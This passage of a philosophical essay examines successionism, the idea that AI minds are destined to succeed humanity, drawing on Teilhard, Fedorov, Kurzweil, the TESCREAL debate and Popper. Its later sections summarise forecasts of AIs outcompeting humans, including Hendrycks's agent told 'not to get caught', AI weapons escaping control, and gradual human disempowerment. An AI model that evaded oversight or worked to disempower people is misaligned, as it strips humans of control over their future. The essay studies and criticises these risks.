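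| Faggella | The people who build AI | A conscious successor that keeps developing | They may come to an end | No | Build only a worthy successor |
| Effective accelerationism | Dissipation of energy and competition | Ever larger and smarter civilisations | It has no settled view | Likely, but in need of help | Speed up growth |

All ten versions give mind a much larger role in the future than it has now. They disagree most about how much individual people matter. Fedorov wanted every dead person back, and Teilhard expected Omega to keep every person who accepts it. By their standards, a brilliant future would be a failure if the people who led up to it were lost. Tsiolkovsky judged a future by its total happiness, so he could call the same future a success. Successionists who would let humanity die out for the sake of better minds reason much as he did.

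Fedorov also differed from Teilhard in needing other planets to house the saved. Teilhard considered whether humanity might settle other worlds, or whether two noospheres might meet across space, but according to Steinhart he regarded expansion through space as a dead end. He expected mankind to reach a critical point on Earth and then leave matter altogether, an event he identified with the return of Christ. Tipler and Kurzweil, by contrast, need intelligence to spread through as much of the universe as it can reach.

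Writers differ on how far the success of intelligence is guaranteed, and on what grounds. In 1988 Tipler defended the principle that intelligence will never die out by arguing that it is beautiful, and that beautiful postulates are more likely to be correct. Steinhart calls this argument very weak. Kepler's explanation of the distances between the planets, which fitted the five regular solids inside one another, was also beautiful, but it was wrong. Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that the fate of the universe is "a decision yet to be made", because intelligence will eventually be able to manipulate even the largest physical forces. He thus treats the growth of intelligence as almost certain but leaves the outcome to the intelligent beings of that time. Steinhart thinks we can argue only that humanity, or some civilisation somewhere, has some probability of getting that far.

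### The torch and the flame

Teilhard and Faggella both compare consciousness to the flame of a torch, and they draw opposite conclusions from it.

Teilhard de Chardin denies that a self can be handed on like a torch. People can give away a coat or pass on a torch because these things are separate from them, but he writes that "we are the very flame of that torch". He adds that a self can give itself only if it continues to exist in the giving, "or the gift will fade away".

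Faggella's flame, in the talk that Vox covered, is consciousness in general, whereas Teilhard's is one particular person. Consciousness in general already passes from parents to children, and it can pass from humans to machines if machines can be conscious, but a particular person cannot be passed on at all. Teilhard knew that consciousness outlives the people who have it, but he denied that this makes up for losing them.

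Faggella could answer that everyone now alive will die anyway, and that the only open question is who comes afterwards. This is a good answer if people live out their lives and gradually choose to have fewer children, but not if the successor takes over by killing people or depriving them of what they need to live. The image of the torch fits both cases, so we cannot use it to judge whether a given succession would be acceptable.

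Teilhard's further claim that Omega preserves each person depends on the assumption that the universe keeps consciousness, which he says he has admitted "by hypothesis". A reader who drops this assumption can still accept what he says about the flame, but will conclude that each death is a permanent loss.

Each man could have come up with the comparison on his own or taken it from a much older source. In the first century BC, the Roman poet Lucretius wrote that the generations of living things pass on the torch of life like runners in a race.

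### Who had read whom

The best evidence of influence is an acknowledgement by the person influenced. Teilhard and Julian Huxley credited each other with particular words, but Huxley believed in evolutionary progress long before they met, so the friendship reinforced his view rather than created it. Tipler named his Omega Point after Teilhard's, and he and Barrow discussed Teilhard in their 1986 book. Tipler kept the framework of a universe that evolves towards a godlike final state but completely replaced the mechanism. The *Notes* on effective accelerationism credit Land.

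Steinhart claims much more. He traces a line from Teilhard through Barrow and Tipler to Moravec, finds a weaker version of the same theory in Kurzweil, and says that many transhumanists work within Teilhard's framework without knowing its origins. He points out that Nick Bostrom's detailed 2005 history of transhumanism mentions Teilhard only once. The link through Tipler is plausible because transhumanists read him. Unconscious influence is much harder to establish, since people who do not know their source cannot cite it.

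Steinhart's method also makes the resemblance look closer than it was. He considers Teilhard's idea of consciousness in atoms and cells obsolete and replaces "consciousness" with "computation", so the law of complexity-consciousness becomes a law of complexity and computation. He then divides Teilhard's history of the universe into Kurzweil's six epochs. Some of the similarity was already in Teilhard, who wrote with excitement about "astonishing electronic computers" and called the noosphere "a stupendous thinking machine". But Steinhart openly wants transhumanists and progressive Christians to cooperate, and a shared intellectual ancestor would help with that.

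He also considers Teilhard almost certainly the first to discuss an acceleration of technology towards superhuman intelligence. The American historian Henry Adams had proposed a law of acceleration in the 1900s and also expected human thought to reach a turning point, though not through machines. The modern idea of the singularity has a different documented source, the British mathematician I. J. Good, whom Vernor Vinge cited. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". His argument is about engineering and doesn't depend on Omega or on evolution having a direction.

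The American AI researcher Ben Goertzel claimed a different ancestry in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), which takes its name from the Russian cosmists. The book includes ten "Cosmist convictions", written largely by the Italian futurist Giulio Prisco. One is that science will eventually resurrect the dead by "copying them to the future". Fedorov also hoped to resurrect the dead, but he regarded it as a debt that children owe to their parents, whereas Goertzel and Prisco list it among the remarkable things that technology will make possible. Their copying is also closer to Tipler's simulations than to Fedorov's search for the particles of the dead. The manifesto is good evidence that Goertzel admired the Russians by 2010, but it does not show that they had shaped Western transhumanism before then.

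There seems to be no evidence that the founders of Western transhumanism had read Fedorov. Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, came closest to Fedorov's programme. He founded cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that later doctors can revive them, and published *The Prospect of Immortality* in the early 1960s. Ettinger credited a 1931 science fiction story by Neil R. Jones, in which a professor has his corpse launched into orbit and machine-bodied aliens revive his brain forty million years later. A substantial extract from Fedorov appeared in English only in 1965, in an anthology of Russian philosophy, and a book-length selection only in 1990. Ettinger could have come across a summary, because a book by the philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev that discussed Fedorov was available in English from 1947. But nothing suggests that he did, and Jones's story was already an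 adequate source.

Later immortalists knew of Fedorov. R. Michael Perry, who works for the American cryonics organisation Alcor, discussed him as a forerunner in *Forever for All* (2000) and wrote an encyclopedia article about him with Charles Tandy, another supporter of cryonics. By then the cryonics movement was more than thirty years old, and its members had reached similar conclusions independently before adopting Fedorov as a forerunner. Soviet intellectuals of the 1970s had likewise grouped earlier thinkers retrospectively as cosmists.

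For several other pairs, resemblance is the only evidence of influence. Tsiolkovsky and Derek Shiller reason alike, but anyone who adds up well-being without regard to whose it is can reach either man's conclusion. Tsiolkovsky and Teilhard both believed that atoms have an inner life, but philosophers had held that view long before them.

### The dispute over "TESCREAL"

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have proposed a much broader family, "TESCREAL", which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (Goertzel's kind, not Fedorov's), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians want to expand life and intelligence without limit, rationalists try to reason and decide better, effective altruists use evidence to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future.

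*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, presents a 2024 paper by Gebru and Torres as an answer to how artificial general intelligence (AGI) became a dominant goal in AI. In the paper, they argue that the values behind this goal come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the eugenicists remain widespread among the people building AGI, who use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. They recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks instead, because people can write safety protocols for those.

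In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres describes being an active member of these movements from 2009 to 2019. Torres has also argued, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, that people who want to race ahead with AI and people who fear it will kill everyone share origins in the bundle.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article in *Asterisk* magazine, Ozy Brennan agrees that the two camps share premises outsiders easily miss. Marc Andreessen wants AI as fast as possible and Eliezer Yudkowsky wants research to stop, but both believe that human minds are not unique, the future will soon become very strange, and intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would first notice that both parties believe in elections and equal laws, and would need the term "liberal democracy" to understand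 their quarrels.

Brennan objects that Torres turns these shared premises into a single creed and writes as if anyone who holds one of the seven views holds them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI without any interest in becoming posthuman. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which explains the paper to general readers, similarly warns that not everyone associated with the ideologies believes all of them, and that many AI workers do not know how close they are to these ideologies. In October 2026 Torres defined a "TESCREAList" as someone who accepts the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley. This definition partly answers Brennan, because people can absorb a worldview without knowing its name. But Torres also calls TESCREAL a movement, and people do not belong to a movement just because they share some of its assumptions.

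The label only partly fits the belief in cosmic purpose. Someone who gives money for malaria nets because they save many lives makes no claim about where evolution is heading. Longtermists usually argue from the number of people who could live in the future, and those who work to prevent extinction do so because they think nothing guarantees our survival. Teilhard believed the opposite. He and Fedorov both believed in a cosmic task, but neither appears in the acronym. Critics of the belief that evolution has chosen our successors will therefore have to identify the people who hold it.

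The charge about eugenics is better supported for some ideologies in the bundle than for others. It is true of Julian Huxley's transhumanism, but people can keep part of a view without keeping the eugenics it began with. Biologists have kept R. A. Fisher's theorem about natural selection, for example, while discarding the eugenic measures he argued for in the closing chapters of the same book. To show that eugenic attitudes persist in AI companies, Gebru and Torres need evidence about what people there believe and what their systems do today. The history of these ideologies can help them decide where to look for that evidence.

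### Does it matter if the belief is a religion?

Torres also calls TESCREALism a "secular religion" that twentieth-century atheists invented to replace the meaning and hope they had lost. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and adds "I'm all for religion" if working together for a better world is enough to make one.

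The German philosopher Karl Löwith gave the comparison its most influential form in *Meaning in History* (1949). He started with nineteenth-century thinkers such as Marx and Hegel and worked backwards to Augustine and the Bible. He argued that the ancient Greeks mostly thought events moved in cycles, while Jews and Christians saw history as a single story leading to a promised fulfilment. Modern believers in progress kept the story and its hopeful ending but gave up the God who had made the promise. In Marx's version, for example, the working class takes the place of the chosen people, and revolution replaces the last judgement. Löwith thought this position was unstable because it kept a Christian hope without the faith that had justified it.

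Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). He noted that "secularisation" once meant the state's seizure of church property, so calling progress a secularised idea implies that modern people have taken something that was not theirs. He denied that they had. In Christian teaching, God ends history by breaking into it from outside, whereas believers in progress expect the future to grow out of what people are already doing. Blumenberg traced the idea of progress to more modest experiences. Astronomers, for instance, needed observations made over many lifetimes, so they had good reason to think of knowledge as something generations build together.

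Blumenberg saw a different connection with Christianity. Christians had taught people to ask what history as a whole is for, and people kept asking after many had stopped accepting the Christian answer. Defenders of progress felt obliged to reply, and tried to use a modest idea to answer a question beyond its scope. Blumenberg called this "reoccupation", because a new idea moves into the position an old one has left.

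Blumenberg's account fits Kurzweil better than Löwith's does. Kurzweil starts with the measurable price of computing and extends the curve. That is progress in Blumenberg's modest sense, and it may produce good forecasts for some years ahead. But the universe that wakes up in Kurzweil's sixth epoch answers the old question of what everything is for, which a price curve cannot answer. Löwith's account applies more directly to Huxley, who set out to found a religion and spoke of humanity's "destiny" after giving up the God who might have assigned it. Teilhard fits neither account, because he kept God. His Omega is part of the series that evolution produces but also stands outside it, so history would end both through its own development and through something beyond it.

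Critics can find a religious pattern almost anywhere if they make it general enough. An essay from the Social Science Research Council divides apocalyptic stories into stages, including a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials and a moment when humanity's survival is at stake. Much writing about AI follows this order, but so would an accurate warning about a pandemic. A theory can also resemble scripture and still be true. In 1931 the Belgian priest and physicist Georges Lemaître proposed that the universe began as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the idea partly because it seemed too close to Genesis, but astronomers accepted the Big Bang after 1965, when they detected radiation left over from it.

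Calling a belief religious therefore does not refute it. The comparison with religion is useful when it leads a critic to ask what supports a particular promise. A Christian who says that history will end well can point to God's promise, and the argument then depends on whether God exists and made it. An atheist who is equally sure of the ending has to find the same assurance in physics or biology.

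## How a forecast about selection becomes a claim about destiny

People who do not expect God or physics to guarantee a future for higher minds may still look for a guarantee in natural selection. Selection needs no goal, and it can act on software as well as on bacteria. If AI systems and the institutions they run compete, the variants that spread best should come to dominate. Several writers have forecast where this selection would lead, and the best-known forecasts are warnings.

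### Forecasts that contain no purpose

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined minds that run on computers, copy themselves quickly and buy parts of their thinking from specialists. A mind could outsource its arithmetic without losing anything it cares about, but if outsourcing each further task were also cheaper, competition would favour minds that kept replacing parts of themselves until nothing remained that could feel anything. Bostrom also described a future in which minds stay conscious but give up whatever doesn't help them compete. He suggested that humour, art and play evolved partly as displays of spare energy and talent, like a peacock's tail. Minds that could prove their quality more efficiently would have no use for them.

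Bostrom regarded both futures as disasters, because a civilisation could be rich and inventive and still contain little or nothing of value. He concluded that our descendants would have to control their own evolution, which would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. A singleton, which could be a democratic world government, could tax agents that merely spread and support those whose lives were worth living. But this remedy carries a large risk, because a singleton that chose badly would have no rival to correct it.

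Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AIs meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection: they differ from one another, new versions resemble old ones, and some versions spread more than others. Hendrycks imagines that most companies tell their AI agents not to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught. That agent can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and also break the law undetected, so it will tend to do better and other companies will copy it. Because AIs could go through many generations in minutes, he expects selection to change them much faster than it changes animals.

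Hendrycks considers evolution by natural selection "assured" once the conditions hold, and thinks only its intensity is in doubt. But dogs and wheat also meet the conditions, and people decide which of them breed. His argument therefore also depends on the claim that competition will take the equivalent decision about AI away from people. He gives the example of leaders who expect certain defeat in a war unless they give their AI weapons more freedom, and who might do so even if they saw a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the weapons. This is plausible, but it means the forecast depends on rivalry, which people can sometimes reduce by agreement.

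Hendrycks does not treat the winners as better. He calls an AI "selfish" if it spreads at others' expense, whether or not it has intentions. In the caption to a diagram of evolution in several domains, he warns that the arrow indicates time and "does not necessarily indicate superiority". In a table, he describes fitter AIs as using more free energy, which civilisation should capture according to the *Notes* on effective accelerationism, yet he compares the AIs that selection would produce to an invasive species. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, calls it "an unfortunate truth" that AIs will be fitter than humans. Hendrycks believes that people can still "escape and thwart Darwinian logic". He recommends safety research, close international cooperation, and several decades in which nobody gives AIs rights or builds AIs that can suffer.

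Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose control even if no AI tried to take it. They think economies and states serve people tolerably well mainly because they need people. Wages make up about 60 per cent of the American economy and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so companies have to please people who earn wages. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did the work, a government funded by taxes on AI companies might have as little reason to listen to its citizens as one funded by oil. Companies and countries that kept humans in charge would lose ground to those that did not. Kulveit and colleagues call the permanent loss of human influence an existential catastrophe, and think it could end in extinction.

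They also explain why selection has often been less harmful than this. An animal usually has to be healthy to reproduce, and one that enjoys eating is less likely to starve, so selection has produced some welfare as a by-product. Harmful ideologies have been limited in a similar way because they needed living believers. AI could remove that limit, since an ideology that spread among machines could survive the ruin of its human followers.

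Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such forecasts society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People who see that they are losing influence may organise to resist, and the expectation of powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the AI arrives. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence public opinion and the law. They propose limiting what AIs may own and taxing what AIs earn, though they expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. Nobody can yet say which pressure would prove stronger. It is also unclear how long selection would continue, because AIs able to preserve their goals exactly might escape it.

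### Two growth rates

A simple example shows how much selection can settle. Suppose that conscious AI agents increase by 10 per cent a year and unconscious ones by 12 per cent, and that at the start only one agent in a hundred is unconscious. The ratio of unconscious to conscious agents begins at 1 to 99 and grows each year by a factor of 1.12/1.10, or about 1.018. After *t* years it is

(1/99) × (1.12/1.10)^*t*.

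The two kinds are equal in number when (1.12/1.10)^*t* = 99, which gives *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.12/1.10), or about 255 years. After another 255 years, or about 510 in total, the kind that began as 1 per cent of the population makes up 99 per cent of it, although nobody planned it.

If the conscious agents grew by 12 per cent instead, the calculation would be the same with the names swapped. It uses two growth rates and a starting share, and has no term for how good anyone's life is. We therefore cannot learn which kind of agent is better from the shares that selection produces.

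We also can't learn from them what happens to the losers. In the example, the number of conscious agents never declines. It would grow more than a billion trillion-fold in 510 years, which no real population could do because it would run out of energy and space. If the total stayed fixed while the ratio changed at the same rate, the number of conscious agents would fall, from 99 in every hundred to one in every hundred. The losers in a competition may therefore be only outnumbered or may die out, depending on how scarce resources are and on what the law lets them keep.

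The result also depends on the growth rates. If a tax of the kind Bostrom suggested reduced the unconscious agents' growth to 11 per cent, their share would take about 508 years to reach half. At 10 per cent it would stay at one in a hundred, and at 9 per cent it would shrink. The arithmetic is certain, but the growth rates depend partly on prices, laws and what people want.

### The premises that turn an outcome into a destiny

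Believers in destiny add at least one of three premises to a forecast about selection: the winner is higher than the loser, the process intends the outcome, or resistance is futile or wrong.

Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, collected statements of all three in his LessWrong essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He quotes Faggella on a kind of mind that is "above man as man is above rodents" and Moravec on machines as "ourselves in more potent form". "Potent" means powerful, and in the example above the unconscious agents are the more powerful ones. To call the winner higher in any sense other than power, a writer needs a separate standard of value, as Hume and Moore would have pointed out. Faggella has one, because he requires a worthy successor to be conscious. But whether a successor meets that standard does not depend on whether it wins the competition.

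The *Notes* make the clearest claim that the process intends its outcome when they refer to the "will of the universe", and Land attributes a purpose to capital. Sutton comes close when he calls AI the universe's next big step, but in his four premises about who will gain power, he asserts that succession is inevitable without claiming that anything intends it.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) also argue that the course of technology is inevitable, without suggesting that technology aims at anything. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water. They note that two inventors independently discovered the modern way of making aluminium in 1886, and that the Aztecs and the Spanish built similar cities after more than 10,000 years of separation. They conclude that physical constraints and economic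 incentives fix the course of technology in advance. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, after working at Epoch AI, a research group that, Fortune reports, Besiroglu had co-founded to study AI's effects on society.

They do not predict the end of humanity either. They expect machines to take over virtually all jobs, and they argue separately that people should be glad of it because it would bring cures, longer lives and greater joy. Readers can accept either claim, that automation is inevitable or that it is desirable, and reject the other. Kulveit is right to list the essay among narratives of inevitability, but arguing that automation is inevitable does not make them successionists.

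Some people call resistance wrong rather than futile. Page did so when he accused Musk of speciesism. In another passage that Kulveit quotes, Sutton compares AIs to children, who "grow into their own beings". The comparison makes anyone who wants to control AIs look like a bad parent.

### If the result is certain, why urge it?

Barnett and colleagues end their essay by asking whether readers want to "help accelerate the inevitable" and announcing that their company, Mechanize, is hiring software engineers. Drago's reply, *Technocalvinism*, compares them to Marx, who considered revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to start one, and to Calvin, who taught that God had already chosen whom to save but still preached to convert people. "He behaved like he was wrong," Drago writes of Calvin. Drago adds that very few people can advance the frontier of AI, so Mechanize has a motive to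 persuade them that its path is predestined.

Calvin answered that God decides the means along with the end, and that preaching is one of the means by which God calls the people he has chosen. An atheist can similarly say that automation is certain because enough people will want to build it. But then automation doesn't depend on any particular engineer taking the job, and if enough engineers refused, it would no longer be certain.

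The better reply compares the activist to a midwife. In the preface to *Capital* (1867), Marx wrote that a society cannot skip the phases of its development or abolish them by decree, but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". A midwife does not cause a birth but can greatly affect how it goes. Likewise, people who are certain that AI will do all the work could still have good reason to influence when and how that happens. Barnett and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they write that "the only real choice" is whether to hasten the change or leave that to others.

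The comparison removes the contradiction, but it does not support hurrying. Midwives try to keep mother and child safe, and doctors may try to delay labour that starts too early. If the timing of automation is not fixed, slowing it down is also possible. The comparison supports successionists even less, because in a succession that ended humanity the mother would die, and a midwife who expected that would do all she could to prevent it.

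### Popper's case against laws of history

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument against inevitability in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He dedicated the book to the victims of the fascist and communist belief in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny". He wrote that such a belief leaves reasonable people only one activity, which he called "social midwifery".

Popper distinguished laws from trends. A law holds whenever its conditions occur, so scientists can test it repeatedly. The evolution of life on Earth happened only once, so a description of it is history, not a law. A trend in that history may last for thousands of years and then change within a decade if the conditions sustaining it change. Moore had made much the same point about the idea that evolution is an ascent. Popper thought that believers in historical destiny overlook the conditions a trend depends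 on and so treat it as a law.

He also argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends strongly on what people discover, and nobody can predict discoveries by scientific means. Anyone who could say today exactly what we will learn tomorrow would already know it. Someone in 1930 who tried to predict the rest of the century would have had to leave out nuclear weapons, since physicists did not discover fission until 1938.

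Predictions can also change what they predict. Jedlička uses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe a rumour that it is failing and withdraw their money. If engineers join AI companies because they think automation is inevitable, and governments give up trying to regulate it for the same reason, their belief may help make the forecast true. The warnings of Hendrycks and Kulveit could instead help prevent what they predict, as both men hope.

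Popper's arguments do not rule out every forecast about AI. We cannot foresee the content of a discovery, but the human brain already proves that general intelligence is physically possible, and we can reasonably expect well-funded researchers to keep getting closer to it. Popper also accepted predictions of the form "if these conditions hold, this will follow". The growth-rate example has that form, and so do most of the warnings. Hendrycks is less cautious. He points out that people predicted eclipses before they understood gravity, and suggests that we can foresee the traits of future AIs in a similar way. Popper had used eclipses to argue the opposite. Astronomers can predict them because the solar system is almost undisturbed from outside and repeats its motions, and neither is true of societies.

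Barnett and colleagues claim that, "to a first approximation", the future of civilisation "has already been fixed". Popper's objection applies fully to this claim. Their evidence is that different inventors and societies have often arrived at the same technologies. Drago answers that they have often failed to do so. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but did not build carts, and the Incas used llamas to carry loads but not to pull anything. He also argues that the claim cannot be tested. If people refrain from developing a technology, the claim's defenders can say that it offered no decisive advantage or that not enough time has passed, as Barnett and colleagues do about human cloning. To make their claim testable, they would have to name in advance the technologies that nobody can hold back and give dates for their development.

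They come closest with nuclear weapons, which they choose as the true test because nothing else can replace them. The result is mixed. Governments did not prevent the invention of nuclear weapons or their spread to several countries. But only nine states have them, although many more could have built them, South Africa dismantled its own, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Drago prefers the example of renewable energy, which governments subsidised for decades until it could compete with coal. It shows that people can create a good substitute where none existed, and he hopes they will do the same with AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. Barnett and colleagues had already argued that a robot that cleans a room alone will always beat a better vacuum cleaner, because a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. This is a strong argument about cost,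 but it settles the matter only if people won't pay, or vote, for something other than the cheapest method.

### Would inevitability change what we ought to do?

If succession were inevitable, nobody would have a duty to prevent it, because people cannot have a duty to do the impossible. But it would not follow that they had a duty to help, or even that they should be glad. Death is inevitable, but that gives doctors no reason to hasten it. Some people hold that whatever is going to prevail must be good. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper called this the theory that "coming might is right". He thought it no better than the theory that might is right, since it only replaces those who hold power now with those who will hold it later.

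Even if succession were inevitable, most of what matters would still be undecided. People might influence when it came, whether the successors were conscious, and whether humans could go on living beside them. These choices would become more important because they would be the only ones left.

An engineer may say that if she refuses the work, somebody else will do it. Sometimes this is true, and her refusal then makes less difference, but that does not make the work right. A customs officer who takes a bribe cannot excuse himself by proving that his colleague would have taken it. Drago sees this appeal to inevitability as the real danger, because it lets people who speed up a harmful technology believe they are blameless.

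The best argument for haste rests on the lives that advanced AI could save, not on inevitability. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could soon cure most diseases, each year of delay might mean tens of millions more deaths, and Barnett and colleagues are right to count longer lives among the benefits. But with more than eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extra extinction risk means an expected loss of more than 80 million lives, even leaving out everyone who might be born later. A year's delay that lowered the risk by one point would therefore be expected to save more lives than it lost. If delay made no difference to the risk, haste would be better. People disagree about whether delay would lower the risk, and they can settle this only by studying the risks, which they would be tempted to ignore if they believed the outcome was destined.

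### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit asks why successionism spreads and sets aside whether it is true. He treats ideas as competitors that vary and spread. An idea may spread because it relieves cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

Most people who work on advanced AI know the argument that it might escape human control, yet they are helping to build it, and they want to think of themselves as good. Kulveit adds that it is sad to imagine machines making human talents obsolete, and frightening to think about extinction. People also want to be on the winning side of history, and they have learned from the past few centuries that new technology usually makes life better. Successionism relieves all of these tensions by casting the builder as a hero and the loss of humanity as progress. Kulveit expects the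 pull to be strongest among people close to the work, and hopes that knowing about it will make them more suspicious of conclusions that flatter them. He grants that people more often resolve the conflict by saying that the good side should build AI first or that the risk is low.

The account is plausible, but Kulveit gives examples of successionist statements rather than evidence of why particular people came to believe them. Dissonance about building AI is not necessary for the belief, since Tsiolkovsky wanted perfect beings to replace imperfect life long before anyone had built a computer. A survey could test the theory by measuring whether people become more favourable to succession after joining an AI company, or whether those who already favour it are more likely to join.

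Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, objected in a comment on the essay. He agreed that such forces are powerful and that people underrate them. But he thought it bad form to explain opponents' beliefs psychologically before answering their arguments, and said one could write a very similar essay about people who worry about AI safety. They too may enjoy being heroes or feeling that they understand a danger others have missed. Ngo would have preferred three essays: a neutral one on how systems of ideas spread, one that refuted successionism, and one that applied the theory to it.

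Kulveit replied that readers find the theory hard to follow without an example, but accepted that he could have used several. He had also put a short list of counterarguments in an appendix. Ngo is still right about the order. Kulveit says openly that he considers successionism false and dangerous, and a reader who does not already agree has no reason to prefer a story about motives to the arguments themselves. Kulveit's own theory supports Ngo here. If ideas can spread for reasons unrelated to their truth, an idea's success is not evidence for it, but a flattering idea may still be true. Succession may therefore be a good thing even if the builders of AI have a strong motive to believe in it.

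### The case for succession without destiny

A successionist can give up all three premises and argue from values alone. On this view, the value of a life depends on how it goes for the one who lives it, not on what that being is made of. If AIs can be conscious, some of them might live far better than we do, without disease or hunger and with deeper knowledge and friendships. They could also live where human bodies cannot, so there might eventually be vastly more good lives than the Earth could support. Choosing not to have children wrongs nobody. Over many generations, people could freely choose to have fewer children and to leave more and more of the world to such AIs. If nobody was killed, deprived or deceived along the way, the last humans might have no complaint, and the future might contain much more good.

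This argument depends on moral premises rather than a cosmic process, so T. H. Huxley's objection to confusing the fittest with the best does not apply to it. One premise is that we have reason to create happy beings simply because they would be happy. Many philosophers deny this, and hold that we should make people happy but have no duty to create new people who would be happy. If they are right, the enormous number of possible AIs does not count in favour of succession. Another premise is that the good experiences of individual humans are the only thing of great value that would disappear with humanity. But a person who loves a language, a town or a family line may reasonably want it to continue without thinking that other beings matter less. Kulveit adds that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that replacing humanity would therefore require force or trickery in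 practice.

As that last objection shows, the argument depends heavily on consent. Some people would surely refuse to be the last of their line, and if their refusal counts, they and their descendants must be able to stay. The argument then supports a world that humans share with AIs, perhaps as a small minority, rather than a world without humans. A successionist who wants a world without humans has to explain why the people who refuse should give way.

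The argument also gives successionists no reason to welcome whatever succession comes. Kulveit accuses them of defending the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be good, then acting as though the kinds we will get by default are good. A successionist who cares about conscious, flourishing successors cannot assume this, because competition rewards AIs for spreading, whether or not they have any experiences. Such a person should take Bostrom's warning at least as seriously as people who want the future to remain human. In the example of the two growth rates, free competition leaves 99 per cent of the world to agents that feel nothing, so this successionist would have to vote for the tax.
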